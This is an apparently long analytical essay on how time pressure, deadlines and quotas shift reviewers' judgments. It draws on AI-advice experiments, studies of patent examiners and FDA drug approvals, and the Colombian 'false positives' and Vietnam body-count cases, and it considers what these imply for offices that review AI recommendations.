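Time pressure hardly changed scores in the groups that had AI advice, while unaided participants lost 15 points. But the scores are per puzzle, so they don't reflect how many puzzles people complete. On these averages, a participant who gets the advice first completes about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without timers, following two or three flawed recommendations, and 29 with timers, following about seven.

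The reported results do not include how often participants followed good advice, so we cannot tell whether timers made people more willing to agree or just more erratic. That distinction matters in the model in which evidence accumulates between two bounds.

In both experiments, people who followed more flawed AI advice than most in the first half tended to do so in the second half as well (p < 0.0001). Standard personality questionnaires did not significantly predict who these people were. In the first experiment, people's behaviour in an opening block with timers predicted their later behaviour. An opening block without timers did not, though that comparison involved only 41 people. If that result holds up, an office that assesses its reviewers in unhurried training sessions will learn little about who approves too readily in a rush.

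An exploratory analysis suggests that delaying the AI's advice helps only participants prone to overreliance. On hard, timed puzzles, they scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The other participants were equally accurate either way, but faster when the advice came first.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Professionals also rely on AI more under time pressure. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred after three-quarters of that time.

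The researchers then measured how far each expert had moved towards the AI's estimate. If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the pathologist's final answer is 50%, the weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. Over 560 AI-assisted assessments, the average weight was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The difference was statistically significant in a one-tailed test, which looks only for an increase (p = 0.005). In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) left out a few assessments for which the measure is undefined and used the stricter two-tailed test. The weights were then 0.48 and 0.54, and the difference was still significant (p = 0.017). Both papers analyse the same 28 people, so the second is not a replication.

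The effect was small. When an expert and the AI disagreed by 20 percentage points, the countdown moved the final answer about one point closer to the AI. Some of that movement was probably sensible. Without AI, the countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With AI, their average error was about 12 points with or without the countdown.

Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a misleading test result. That matters more to a patient than the average error. The AI reduced the average error, but it led experts from the right side of the threshold to the wrong one in 38 assessments and from the wrong side to the right one in 29. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign here that the AI improved the decision that depends on the estimate.

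Time pressure did not make these harmful reversals more common. They occurred in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The experts' errors in those cases were larger under the countdown, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

Experts with longer careers gave the AI less weight, and those who felt more confident while using it gave it more. Without the countdown, experts tended to follow the AI most closely when it repeated their own earlier mistakes. This tendency looked weaker under the countdown, perhaps because hurried experts followed the AI whether or not it agreed with them.

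Rosbach and colleagues caution that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of specimens waiting rather than from a countdown on each. A pathologist with a full tray can hurry through the easy slides and spend the saved time on a hard one. A fixed ten-second limit discourages this.

### When haste makes people ignore the AI

Some experiments have found that hurried people rely on AI less. Swaroop and colleagues describe one by Cao and colleagues, in which people gave a first answer and then saw the AI's. Giving them less time to study the problem did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI, and giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine staff, cites a similar finding that people with more time were more likely to switch from their first answer to the AI's.

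The two sets of results could both be explained if people in a hurry choose whichever answer takes less effort. They would then agree with a recommendation they see first, but keep their own answer if they have already given one. Ignoring the AI can also take less effort. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a field study of radiologists in which staff in two of three departments stopped considering the AI's advice because they found it too laborious to deal with. If this explanation is right, the effect of time pressure in the benefits office depends on whether the reviewer sees the AI's completed form before or after writing down her own view.

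AI help does not necessarily leave people with more attention for checking. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) used reaction times to measure the mental workload of people reading Java code. AI assistance increased their workload, and it stayed higher during a later quiz that they took without the AI. Experience with Java made no significant difference (p = 0.828).

Deadlines can change how people work without clearly changing what they hand in. *Offloading Score* (2026) gave 40 experienced freelance developers either one or four hours for programming tasks. The groups differed significantly in how much of the planning, writing and checking they left to AI (p = 0.018), but not in the share of AI-written code they kept (p = 0.072).

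In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who believed that more depended on their diagnoses took longer to make them when they had AI support. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation, and both groups trusted the AI about equally. In the low-stakes group, when decisions were slower, people were more likely to keep a correct answer despite wrong advice, but less likely to accept correct advice. Extra time seems to have accompanied general scepticism more than a better ability to spot bad advice. This is only a correlation, and people may have been slow because they already doubted the AI.

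*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) summarises experiments in which overreliance increased over repeated sessions, even when the sessions were short and spread over a longer period. Tiredness is therefore an unlikely cause. Of the experiments in this section, these come closest to threshold drift in an office. The increase is compatible with the stable differences that Swaroop and colleagues found, since everyone can become less careful while the same people remain the least careful. Participants also overrelied on AI much more for difficult decisions than for easy ones. This is worrying for a pipeline under a quota, because the extra cases that a lower threshold lets in are mostly ambiguous.

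### A category that widens as its cases run out

People can also lower their standards when they have no AI and no reason to hurry. For *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. Half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for some students, but for the others that share began to fall after 200 dots and ended at 6%. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not. The change was greatest for the ambiguous colours in the middle.

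Two further studies involved judgements closer to a reviewer's. In one, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. When threatening faces became rare, the students began to see milder ones as threats. In the other, 84 students acted as an ethics committee and read 240 short research proposals. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students then rejected more of the borderline proposals. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually cause itching.

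The shift appeared even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, and also when the drop was sudden. Telling students to judge the same colour the same way throughout did not help. When the researchers also offered $10 to each of the five most consistent participants, the shift was still clear, but about 30% smaller on the paper's statistical measure than with no instruction. In another study, blue dots became more common instead, and students narrowed their idea of blue.

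A benefits office that reduces fraud might therefore start to treat untidy but honest claims as suspicious, without pressure from its director. However, the students were judging things with no correct answer, and they got no feedback on their judgments.

### Why people also miss rare targets

Research on visual search had found the opposite effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching pictures for a target miss it more often when it is rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% or fewer of the pictures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that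 appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Levari and Wolfe later worked together on the contradiction. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether dots were blue while the share of blue ones dropped from 50% to 10%. Each person did the task twice, once with feedback after every dot and once without. In results from 51 people, participants called fewer dots blue as blue became rare when they got feedback, and more when they did not. Their ability to tell the colours apart stayed much the same, so the threshold had moved. In a pilot study, it shifted by 1.2 standard deviations with feedback and by 0.6 in the opposite direction without it.

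The researchers suggest that people without feedback can monitor only how often they say yes. When yeses become rare, they suspect they have become too strict, so they relax their standard. People with feedback can see their mistakes, and when targets are rare, more of those mistakes are false positives, so they become stricter.

A second experiment, in which 48 people judged rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had first done the task with feedback did not widen the category when they later worked without it. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, extended the comparison to visual search, where people looked for a letter T among Ls. When the T was rare, misses rose among the 106 people who had feedback. Among the 98 without feedback, false alarms rose and misses did not reliably change.

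On this evidence, people should miss more targets when they get prompt feedback on their errors, and widen the category when they do not. Feedback is probably not the whole explanation. Lyu and colleagues cite a study of fingerprint examiners, who became stricter with feedback but did not shift without it. Professional training may keep people from widening a category, or the category may be harder to widen for fingerprints than for colours.

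Most reviewers of AI recommendations get feedback that is late, patchy or one-sided, and Lyu and colleagues say that the effects of partial feedback are unknown. They describe one suggestive experiment, in which researchers falsely told people that they had missed targets. Those people then found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Staff at a benefits office would get a similar signal if newspapers reported every fraud the office missed while wronged tenants stayed silent.

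An AI recommender also controls how rare true cases are among the files reviewers see. In the earlier example of 100,000 people, lowering the cutoff from 3 to 1.5 reduced the share of true cases among those flagged from 71% to 17%. If reviewers without feedback respond as Levari's students did, they will relax their own standard just as the flags become weaker. None of these experiments tested whether the two effects occur together.

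Making people slow down may not stop them from missing rare targets. *Individual differences* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for these misses, including forcing slower responses and having people search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these bursts also increased false alarms.

### Haste without quotas

Most experiments on pressure and AI advice vary the time available, and few impose an output quota. No participant in the experiments described here had to produce a set number of positive results. The alien puzzles came closest to throughput pressure, because participants had to treat as many patients as they could, but no answer counted more towards a target than any other.

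If Lyu and colleagues are right that people widened their categories to keep up their usual rate of yeses, they behaved somewhat as if they had set themselves a quota. A real quota would add a deadline and a reward for each yes. On a day when too few cases turn up, as has reportedly happened to Israeli targeting officers in Gaza, the reward and the rarity of cases would both lower the threshold for a yes.

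Researchers could test this with existing methods. Two groups would judge the same files with the same AI recommendations, but only one group would have to find a fixed number of positives by the end of the session. Benk and Miller's analysis of word puzzles shows how to separate how much evidence people require from how well they judge it. Repeating that analysis throughout the session would show whether the threshold falls and recovers as the reward model predicts.

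## Natural experiments on patent examiners, drug reviewers and Colombian soldiers

Governments sometimes unintentionally run something close to the experiment just described on real officials. A promotion reduces the time one patent examiner gets for each application while a colleague's stays the same, or a new law sets a deadline where there was none. Economists call this a *natural experiment* when the pressure changes for reasons unrelated to the merit of the cases.

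Case histories usually can't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of harder cases. If a police chief demands more arrests and wrongful arrests go up, rising crime may have both prompted the demand and brought harder cases, in which officers would have made more mistakes anyway. When a patent examiner loses hours because of a promotion, the inventions she reviews are much the same as before, so the lost hours are a likelier explanation for any change in her decisions. Research on American patents separates the two effects best. Research on drug approvals does so in part, and research on the Colombian army does so least, because the war was changing at the same time as the soldiers' rewards.

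### Fewer hours per patent

An examiner at the US Patent Office spends an average of 19 hours reading an application, searching earlier patents and publications, writing a decision and answering the applicant's arguments. The office sets these hours by technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by 10 to 15%. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using 1.4 million applications that reached a final decision by July 2012.

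Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so a newly promoted examiner should not get easier ones. To check this, Frakes and Wasserman compared the share of applications from large organisations, which an examiner cannot influence, across grades. The share rose by a few points in the grades below 12 and stayed the same from grade 12 upwards.

The table shows the hours for one field, artificial intelligence, and the rise in the grant rate across all fields.

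| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Grant rate compared with grade 7 | The same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | | |
| 9 | 39.5 | +2.8 points | +1.2 |
| 11 | 35.1 | +6.4 | +1.6 |
| 12 | 31.6 | +10.2 | +3.2 |
| 13 | 27.5 | +13.5 | +5.0 |
| 13, with partial signing authority | 25.3 | +16.1 | +7.7 |
| 14 | 23.4 | +19.0 | +10.8 |

The office granted 68% of all applications in these years. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner were given the same hours as a grade 7 examiner, the rate would be about 14 percentage points lower, or 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

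Haste favours the applicant because the law presumes that an application deserves a patent, and an examiner who cannot set out reasons for refusing must grant it. The most laborious reason to set out is that the invention is obvious, because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents and argue that a skilled person would have thought of combining them. Between grades 7 and 14, obviousness fell by 4.4 points as a share of all rejections, from an average of about 45%. Examiners also seem to have searched less. In the patents they granted, the share of cited earlier work that the examiner had found, rather than the applicant, fell by 4 points from an average of about 55%. Rejections of inventions for being useless or of a kind that no one can patent, which require no search, did not fall.

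So the examiners' idea of what deserves a patent may not have changed. They had less time to look for reasons to refuse, and found fewer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift away from slow, unrewarded work, although here the office cut the time and added no bonus.

### Experience, supervision and "bad" patents

More senior examiners usually have more experience, and experience alone might raise grant rates. But examiners earn promotion after different numbers of years, so Frakes and Wasserman could estimate the effects of promotion and experience separately. Among examiners of the same grade, grant rates rose by about 8 percentage points over the first few years, held steady until about the fifth, and then fell. Those with 14 or more years of experience granted patents no more often than beginners.

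In the higher grades, the grant rate jumps at promotion and eventually declines. By the ninth year at grade 14, it is about 7 percentage points below its level on arrival. Obviousness rejections drop at promotion and then recover. After each promotion, examiners may have to learn again how to find good reasons for refusal in the time they have. The decline also makes higher pay an unlikely explanation for the jump, because salaries keep rising within a grade. But few examiners stay long in the grades below 14, so the evidence about experience in those grades comes mainly from people who were promoted slowly.

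A change in supervision is harder to rule out. Up to grade 13, a colleague with full signing authority reviews an examiner's decisions. The second step within grade 13 lets examiners sign their first letters to applicants alone, and grade 14 lets them sign everything. In the estimates that control for experience, these two steps account for 5.8 of the 10.8 points, although they remove only about 4 of the 22 hours that an examiner of AI patents loses through promotions. Each lost hour may matter more when few are left, but the loss of review may also have contributed. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. They add that examiners who had merely become lazy would have had no particular reason to make fewer obviousness rejections.

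An increase in grants does not show that the additional patents were bad. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. If they don't, examiners with more hours may be refusing good inventions, and some of the extra grants may correct this mistake. The evidence against this possibility is indirect. Owners were 21 points less likely to renew patents granted by grade 14 examiners than those granted by grade 7 examiners after four years, and 42 points less likely after eight. But renewal indicates whether a patent is worth money to its owner, not whether a court would uphold it.

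The eight-year figure is also too large for the additional patents to explain. If the grant rate rises from about 54% to 73%, the extra patents make up about 26% of those granted at grade 14. Even if owners abandoned all of them, the renewal rate would fall by at most 26 points, so something else must have contributed. Hurried examiners may have granted weaker versions of patents that they would have granted anyway, or the estimate may reflect some other change in the few years it covers. Patents granted by grade 14 examiners also received fewer citations from later patents than those granted by grade 11 examiners, but only by about 6%.

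Frakes and Wasserman think it sensible to give proven examiners somewhat less time, and question only whether the best ones can do the job in half the time. They do not claim that more hours would be worth the expense.

### Deadlines for new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limits for reviewing new drugs in the two decades before 1992. That year Congress let the agency collect fees from drug companies, and in return it promised faster decisions. Ordinary applications had a deadline of 12 months, which a 1997 law shortened to 10, and priority drugs had a deadline of six months. The FDA had to meet the deadline for 90% of drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

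*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. It calculated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of review, if it had not already done so. After the law, a priority drug was eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, and the rate fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the law, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. For ordinary drugs, approvals rose in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months and in the tenth month once it was 10. Because the peak moved with the deadline, it is hard to explain by the characteristics of the drugs.

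The dispute is about whether these approvals were worse. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that severe safety problems later emerged in 14% of the drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of the others. The FDA pointed out errors in the data. That July, Carpenter admitted missing four or five "black box" warnings (prominent safety warnings on a drug's label) but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226.

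Those percentages are about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a handful could change the comparison substantially. In their 2012 paper, Carpenter and his new colleagues studied 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the treatment and the company's experience. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons.

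Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reject this result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the 2012 analysis contains clear errors and omits obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and adding controls, they found that the link between time limits and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Neither side was neutral, since Lanthier and Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had both published criticism of the 2008 study, and Carpenter was defending his own work.

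The drugs that the FDA approves just before its deadline are not a random sample, even though the date itself is arbitrary. A drug with clean results may be approved early, while one with a worrying side effect may keep reviewers debating until the last few weeks. That second drug might have caused problems however long the review had lasted. The safety finding is therefore weaker than the patent result, where the timing of the pressure had little to do with the application.

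A later warning doesn't prove that the FDA should have refused the drug, either. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the rush mainly harmed the last stage of review, when officials settle the label's wording and decide how to tell doctors about the risks. If so, the FDA may have correctly approved the drug but issued it with the wrong instructions.

### Approvals in December

Drug regulators also hurry when no rule tells them to. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected data on drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of approvals, more than twice the average of the other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. They rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving and in the Asian countries in the week before Lunar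 New Year, but neither showed a rise before the other's holiday.

Cohen and colleagues found no formal target that could account for this. The FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September, and its review deadlines run from the date of each application. Companies did not seem to time their applications to get a December decision, and December's drugs were no more novel in chemistry or function. Regulators apparently wanted to finish pending work before a break.

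The December rise was especially large in years when regulators had approved few drugs before then, as the reward model predicts for people who are behind on a quota. Drugs approved in these crowded Decembers had more reported side effects than those approved in other Decembers, and drugs approved before the informal deadlines had more reported hospitalisations and deaths than other drugs for the same disease. Cohen and colleagues estimate very roughly that hurried review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not count the patients who benefited from getting the drugs sooner, and they accept that some haste might do good if regulators are normally too cautious.

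The FDA replied that its deadlines had reduced the problem. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* cites a spokesperson as saying that from the 1980s until 1992, almost 40% of approvals came in December, and that they had been more spread out since. If so, a separate deadline for each file is better than one shared year-end date, because reviewers do not have to finish everything at once.

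Neither group of researchers could observe when the FDA rejected drugs. If rejections also bunch before a deadline, reviewers are just finishing more cases, but if only approvals do, they are favouring approval. Cohen and colleagues suspect that reviewers favour approval, because the public sees the number of new drugs at once, while side effects may take years to appear.

### Rewards for dead guerrillas

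After Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002, the Colombian army stepped up its war against left-wing guerrillas and began to reward units directly for each enemy they killed. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) dates these rewards to 2003–2008 and compares them to the American body count in Vietnam. The rewards included money, medals, promotions and leave. One soldier told a United Nations investigator that his unit would get 15 days off for a killing, and that soldiers tried to earn leave before important holidays.

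A secret army directive of November 2005 put part of the system in writing. It capped the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders but not for ordinary fighters. Soldiers did not need a superior's approval before an operation and could justify a killing with intelligence they produced afterwards. The payments were meant for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some soldiers received them.

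Soldiers abducted civilians or lured them to remote places, killed them, put weapons on the bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Investigators found one victim with his boots on the wrong feet and others with guns that nobody had fired. Colombians call these cases "false positives", but the soldiers were falsifying their results, not mistaking civilians for guerrillas, so the killings did not involve a threshold of evidence.

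Acemoglu and colleagues took their counts from CINEP, a Jesuit organisation that gathers reports from newspapers and from people on the ground, especially clergy. It therefore had no stake in the army's figures. They analysed 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010:

| Yearly average per municipality | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed and reported as guerrillas | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
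| Guerrillas and paramilitaries killed | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |
| Brigades led by colonels | 11% | 22% | 44% |

Killings of civilians rose about ninefold, while killings of real fighters fell. CINEP's conservative list has 1,513 victims between 1988 and 2011. Newspapers drawing on judicial investigations have reported more than 4,000 possible victims, and the UN human rights office put the number at up to 5,000. The Defence Ministry's statistics made the war look successful. They implied that the army had killed, captured or demobilised more than 50,000 guerrillas between 2002 and 2007, when estimates put the guerrillas' strength at about 15,000.

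### Colonels and courts

The national rise in killings is not enough to establish that the rewards caused them, because peace talks had also collapsed and the guerrillas were retreating to remoter areas. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked for places where the rewards should have had more effect. Generals normally commanded brigades, but the army grew so fast that it ran short of generals and had to use colonels. Colonels had more to gain from a high kill count, since promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career.

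They also compared places with strong and weak courts, measuring the weakness of courts by the share of complaints against public officials in the late 1990s that concerned the judiciary. Where courts were weak, soldiers could more easily pass off a dead civilian as a guerrilla.

During the reward years, the killings of civilians rose more where colonels commanded and more where courts were weak. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated what would have happened if generals had led every brigade, and separately if every municipality had had courts as good as the best:

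| Change from what happened | Civilians killed | Guerrillas and paramilitaries killed |
|---|---|---|
| Generals in command everywhere | about 6% fewer | about 2% fewer |
| Courts everywhere as good as the best | about 9.5% fewer | 1–2% more |

The last column shows no sign that soldiers killed more guerrillas where courts were weak. They should have if the civilian deaths were accidents of heavier fighting, so the result is some evidence against that explanation. Good courts would thus have saved civilians with no evident harm to the war effort.

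The percentages are small beside the ninefold rise. Most of the increase occurred nationwide, including in places with generals and decent courts. The comparisons show where the rewards did more damage, but not how many people would have lived if the army had never offered them. Acemoglu and colleagues say that their estimates are not causal effects. The result for courts is more robust than the one for colonels, which shrinks by 30 to 50% when the analysis allows each municipality its own long-term trend, and loses statistical significance in some versions.

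Two facts make the rewards a more convincing explanation than the officers' inexperience. Before the rewards, killings had followed a similar trend in places with colonels or weak courts as elsewhere. After 2008 the differences between these places and others disappeared, although colonels led an even larger share of brigades. In one brigade, a colonel had set killing quotas, and officers who missed them lost their posts. After a general took over and started an investigation, reported killings fell from 181 a year to 60.

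The killings declined nationwide after the press revealed in 2008 that the army had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá. The government then changed the directives, dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors. Because these steps came at almost the same time, nobody can say how much each contributed to the decline.

The rewards brought the army little military benefit. Guerrilla and paramilitary attacks fell no faster where colonels commanded, and government attacks on armed groups declined there. The courts in those places may also have deteriorated, since a growing share of complaints against officials concerned the judiciary. Some officers had tried to corrupt or obstruct judges. The finding about courts is less secure, however, because the figures already showed an unusual pattern in 2002 that disappears only when the most extreme observations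 are excluded.

### What carries over to AI recommendations

The patent examiners had less time, the drug reviewers faced deadlines, and the soldiers were rewarded for each kill they reported. Only the soldiers had a strong reason to fabricate results. The effect of reduced time and deadlines was subtler, because they made one answer easier to give than the other.

None of these officials was checking an AI's proposals, but a patent examiner does similar work. She receives an argument for a particular answer, with supporting evidence, and must accept it unless she can give reasons not to. When her hours fell, she accepted more often and relied more on evidence the applicant had supplied. Benefits reviewers with less time per file would probably likewise rely more on the records the AI had attached. Whether they also stopped more payments would again depend on which decision took less work.

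Managers who buy an AI recommender may reason as the Patent Office does when it promotes examiners, that faster work means each case needs less time. This is sound only if they cut no more time than the tool saves. AI can search old documents quickly, so it could help with the work that hurried examiners neglected. But a tool that only drafts decisions saves no time on the search for evidence.

Any office that records the dates of its decisions can run an inexpensive test based on the drug studies, checking whether approvals of AI recommendations increase before month-ends and reporting dates, and whether later appeals overturn those approvals more often. It should also count refusals, which the drug researchers could not do. If approvals increased but refusals did not, that would suggest that reviewers were favouring approval, although the same pattern would appear if the AI happened to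 send its strongest cases late in the month.

The Colombian evidence applies most directly where the people who act on a recommendation also report whether it was right. An AI recommender can make fabrication harder by keeping a dated record of who was flagged and on what evidence before anyone acted. The record doesn't prevent fabrication if people can ask the system for a score after acting, as the soldiers could with their intelligence reports.

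## The body count in Vietnam

American units in Vietnam reported their own kill counts, as Colombian soldiers later did, and their commanders' careers depended partly on those counts. The counts mattered so much because the United States never allowed its army to launch large ground invasions of North Vietnam or Laos. According to Moïse's *The War in Numbers*, the military instead placed much of its hope in attrition, which meant killing communist soldiers in South Vietnam faster than the enemy could replace them. The American headquarters, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), could not tell whether this was working without knowing how many had died.

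In the early 1960s, one of the two main measures of progress was the number of weapons each side captured from the other. Moïse considers those figures much more reliable than those on enemy losses. After the Americans sent large forces in 1965, attention moved to the size of each army and its casualties.

### From the platoon to headquarters

In principle, the official figure was the sum of the bodies that combat units counted on the battlefield. In November 1967, the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, whose monthly reports Thayer (1975) collected in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*, explained that the enemy carried off some of its dead, jungle and swamp hid others, and snipers made searching dangerous. Artillery and bombs also killed people where no American went. These problems made the count too low, but officers also had strong reasons to exaggerate it when a battle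 had gone badly.

Units then radioed the number up the chain of command. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled superiors asking for his body count after a battle. When he said he did not know, they told him to make one up, and he would say something like 250 to get rid of them. At the top, MACV added 35 enemy losses for every 100 bodies reported, real or invented, to allow for wounded men who would die later or never fight again.

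An officer who reported low counts damaged his chances of promotion. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) adds that officers usually held field commands for only six or twelve months. That was too short to build support for the government in a district, so the body count was the one measure a commander could reliably improve before he left.

### Invented guerrillas and dead farmers

An officer who reports 250 dead when his men found 40 has falsified a report without killing anyone. If soldiers shoot a farmer and report him as a guerrilla, the farmer is a false positive, and the pressure for a high body count may have lowered the threshold for killing him.

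A dead farmer could be recorded as a success, just as Mrs Novak's stopped payment could. Even when civilians died in crossfire, counting them as enemies taught soldiers that they would also get credit for shooting when they were unsure of the target.

Officers' testimony mostly concerns false reporting. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, sent a questionnaire to 173 generals who had commanded in Vietnam. Jones (2026) reports that 64% replied and that 61% of those called body counts "often inflated". The US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970) surveyed 415 officers, most of them lieutenant colonels and colonels. When describing how practice fell short of the Army's ideals, they most often mentioned distorted reports (189 responses), and they blamed unrealistic goals and quotas in 126 responses. The study lists the body count among several areas where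 reported and real accomplishments differed. But the 189 responses also covered distorted evaluations of officers, and neither survey established whether soldiers were killing people on weaker evidence.

### Operation Speedy Express

The best evidence on that comes from the Mekong Delta, home to nearly six million people. In late 1968, with peace talks under way in Paris, American officials were rushing to bring the Delta under South Vietnamese control. The Ninth Infantry Division carried out Operation Speedy Express there from December 1968 to May 1969, mostly under Major General Julian Ewell. Type Investigations reports 10,899 enemy dead, 748 captured weapons and 267 American dead.

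The American Conservative's *When 'High Body Count' Was an American War Policy* (2019) reports that the division claimed 24 enemy dead for each American killed in December and 134 in April. The American average had been about ten. The reporter Nick Turse wrote both articles, so they do not corroborate each other, though they draw on Army documents and interviews with named officers.

A rising kill ratio does not by itself show that soldiers were killing civilians, because American deaths are the denominator and anything that kept Americans safer would have raised it. In December the division also introduced night flights, in which spotters with early night-vision equipment marked targets for helicopter gunships. These flights might have raised the ratio by finding more guerrillas at less risk, but they would also have raised it if the people they killed were unarmed farmers.

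The second explanation is more likely, given what the crews accepted as evidence that someone was an enemy. In 1970 an anonymous sergeant from the division wrote to General William Westmoreland, the Army chief of staff and former commander in Vietnam, that troops shot anyone who ran, and that helicopters would hover over a man in a field until he got scared and ran. Major William Taylor recalled flying with Colonel Ira Hunt, Ewell's deputy, when the door gunner opened fire on people in a rice paddy. Hunt told him that their black pyjamas identified them as Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas, although Taylor had thought that field workers wore the same clothes. Ewell himself said after the war that at night "anybody that was out there was fair game".

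Some of this was official policy, since commanders had declared parts of the Delta "free-fire zones". In other cases, officers used false reports to get around a safeguard. According to the sergeant, an artillery observer would refuse to shell a village because his map marked it as populated. The battalion commander would then falsely declare contact with the enemy, and the observer would fire.

Louis Janowski, an American adviser, described similar helicopter missions elsewhere in the Delta. He believed that if 8% of the people in an area were Viet Cong, about 8% of those the missions killed were too. Precision would then equal the base rate, meaning the crews would have been choosing targets no better than chance. Janowski based this on flights in which he had evacuated wounded children and old people, not on a count. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes an account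 of a lieutenant choosing artillery targets by picking random points on a map of areas where the rules allowed night firing. "Intelligence targets" in that zone had been chosen this way for several months.

### What 748 weapons can show

A captured rifle is harder to invent than a body because the unit has to hand the rifle in. The sergeant wrote that his comrades explained missing weapons by saying the weapons had been destroyed by bullets or had fallen into a canal or paddy. He pointed out that many canals and all the paddies had no water in the dry season.

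The division reported about 15 bodies for every weapon. In one week of April it reported 699 bodies and nine weapons, or 78 to one. How suspicious these figures are depends on how often soldiers recovered a weapon after killing a real fighter, which nobody recorded. The table tries several rates on the whole operation:

| Fighters killed for each weapon recovered (assumed) | Armed fighters among the 10,899 | Everyone else |
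|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,244 | 8,655 |
| 5 | 3,740 | 7,159 |
| 8 | 5,984 | 4,915 |
| About 15 | 10,899 | 0 |

"Everyone else" includes civilians, unarmed guerrillas and people who never existed. Invented bodies and dead farmers raise the ratio equally, so telling them apart requires evidence that people were hurt. Kevin Buckley and Alex Shimkin of *Newsweek* found some in the records of the provincial hospital in Ben Tre. The hospital treated 1,882 civilians with war injuries during the operation, and American firepower had wounded 76% of them, or about 1,430. It served only a small part of the Delta. Its records do not show how many civilians died or entered the body count, but they make it unlikely that all the surplus bodies were invented.

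MACV confirmed the ratio to Buckley in 1971 but argued that many of the dead were unarmed guerrillas. It also said that helicopters had inflicted a high percentage of the casualties and that a high percentage had occurred at night. Helicopter crews who did not land could not have collected weapons. Real fighters could also die without leaving many weapons behind. Thayer's collection includes a captured notebook from December 1965 in which a Viet Cong force recorded more than 20 dead but only two rifles and a carbine lost in one operation. An ordinary battle could therefore produce at least seven bodies per weapon, so the table's lower rates may raise too much suspicion.

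Major Edwin Deagle, the second-in-command of one of the division's ten infantry battalions, calculated that his battalion had captured 40% of the weapons taken by the whole division. South Vietnamese forces fighting alongside the division captured more than ten times as many weapons as it did. Wet ground and enemy habits can hardly explain such large differences between units in the same region, although the units may have had different missions. *Newsweek*'s sources also said that the guerrillas were not short of arms.

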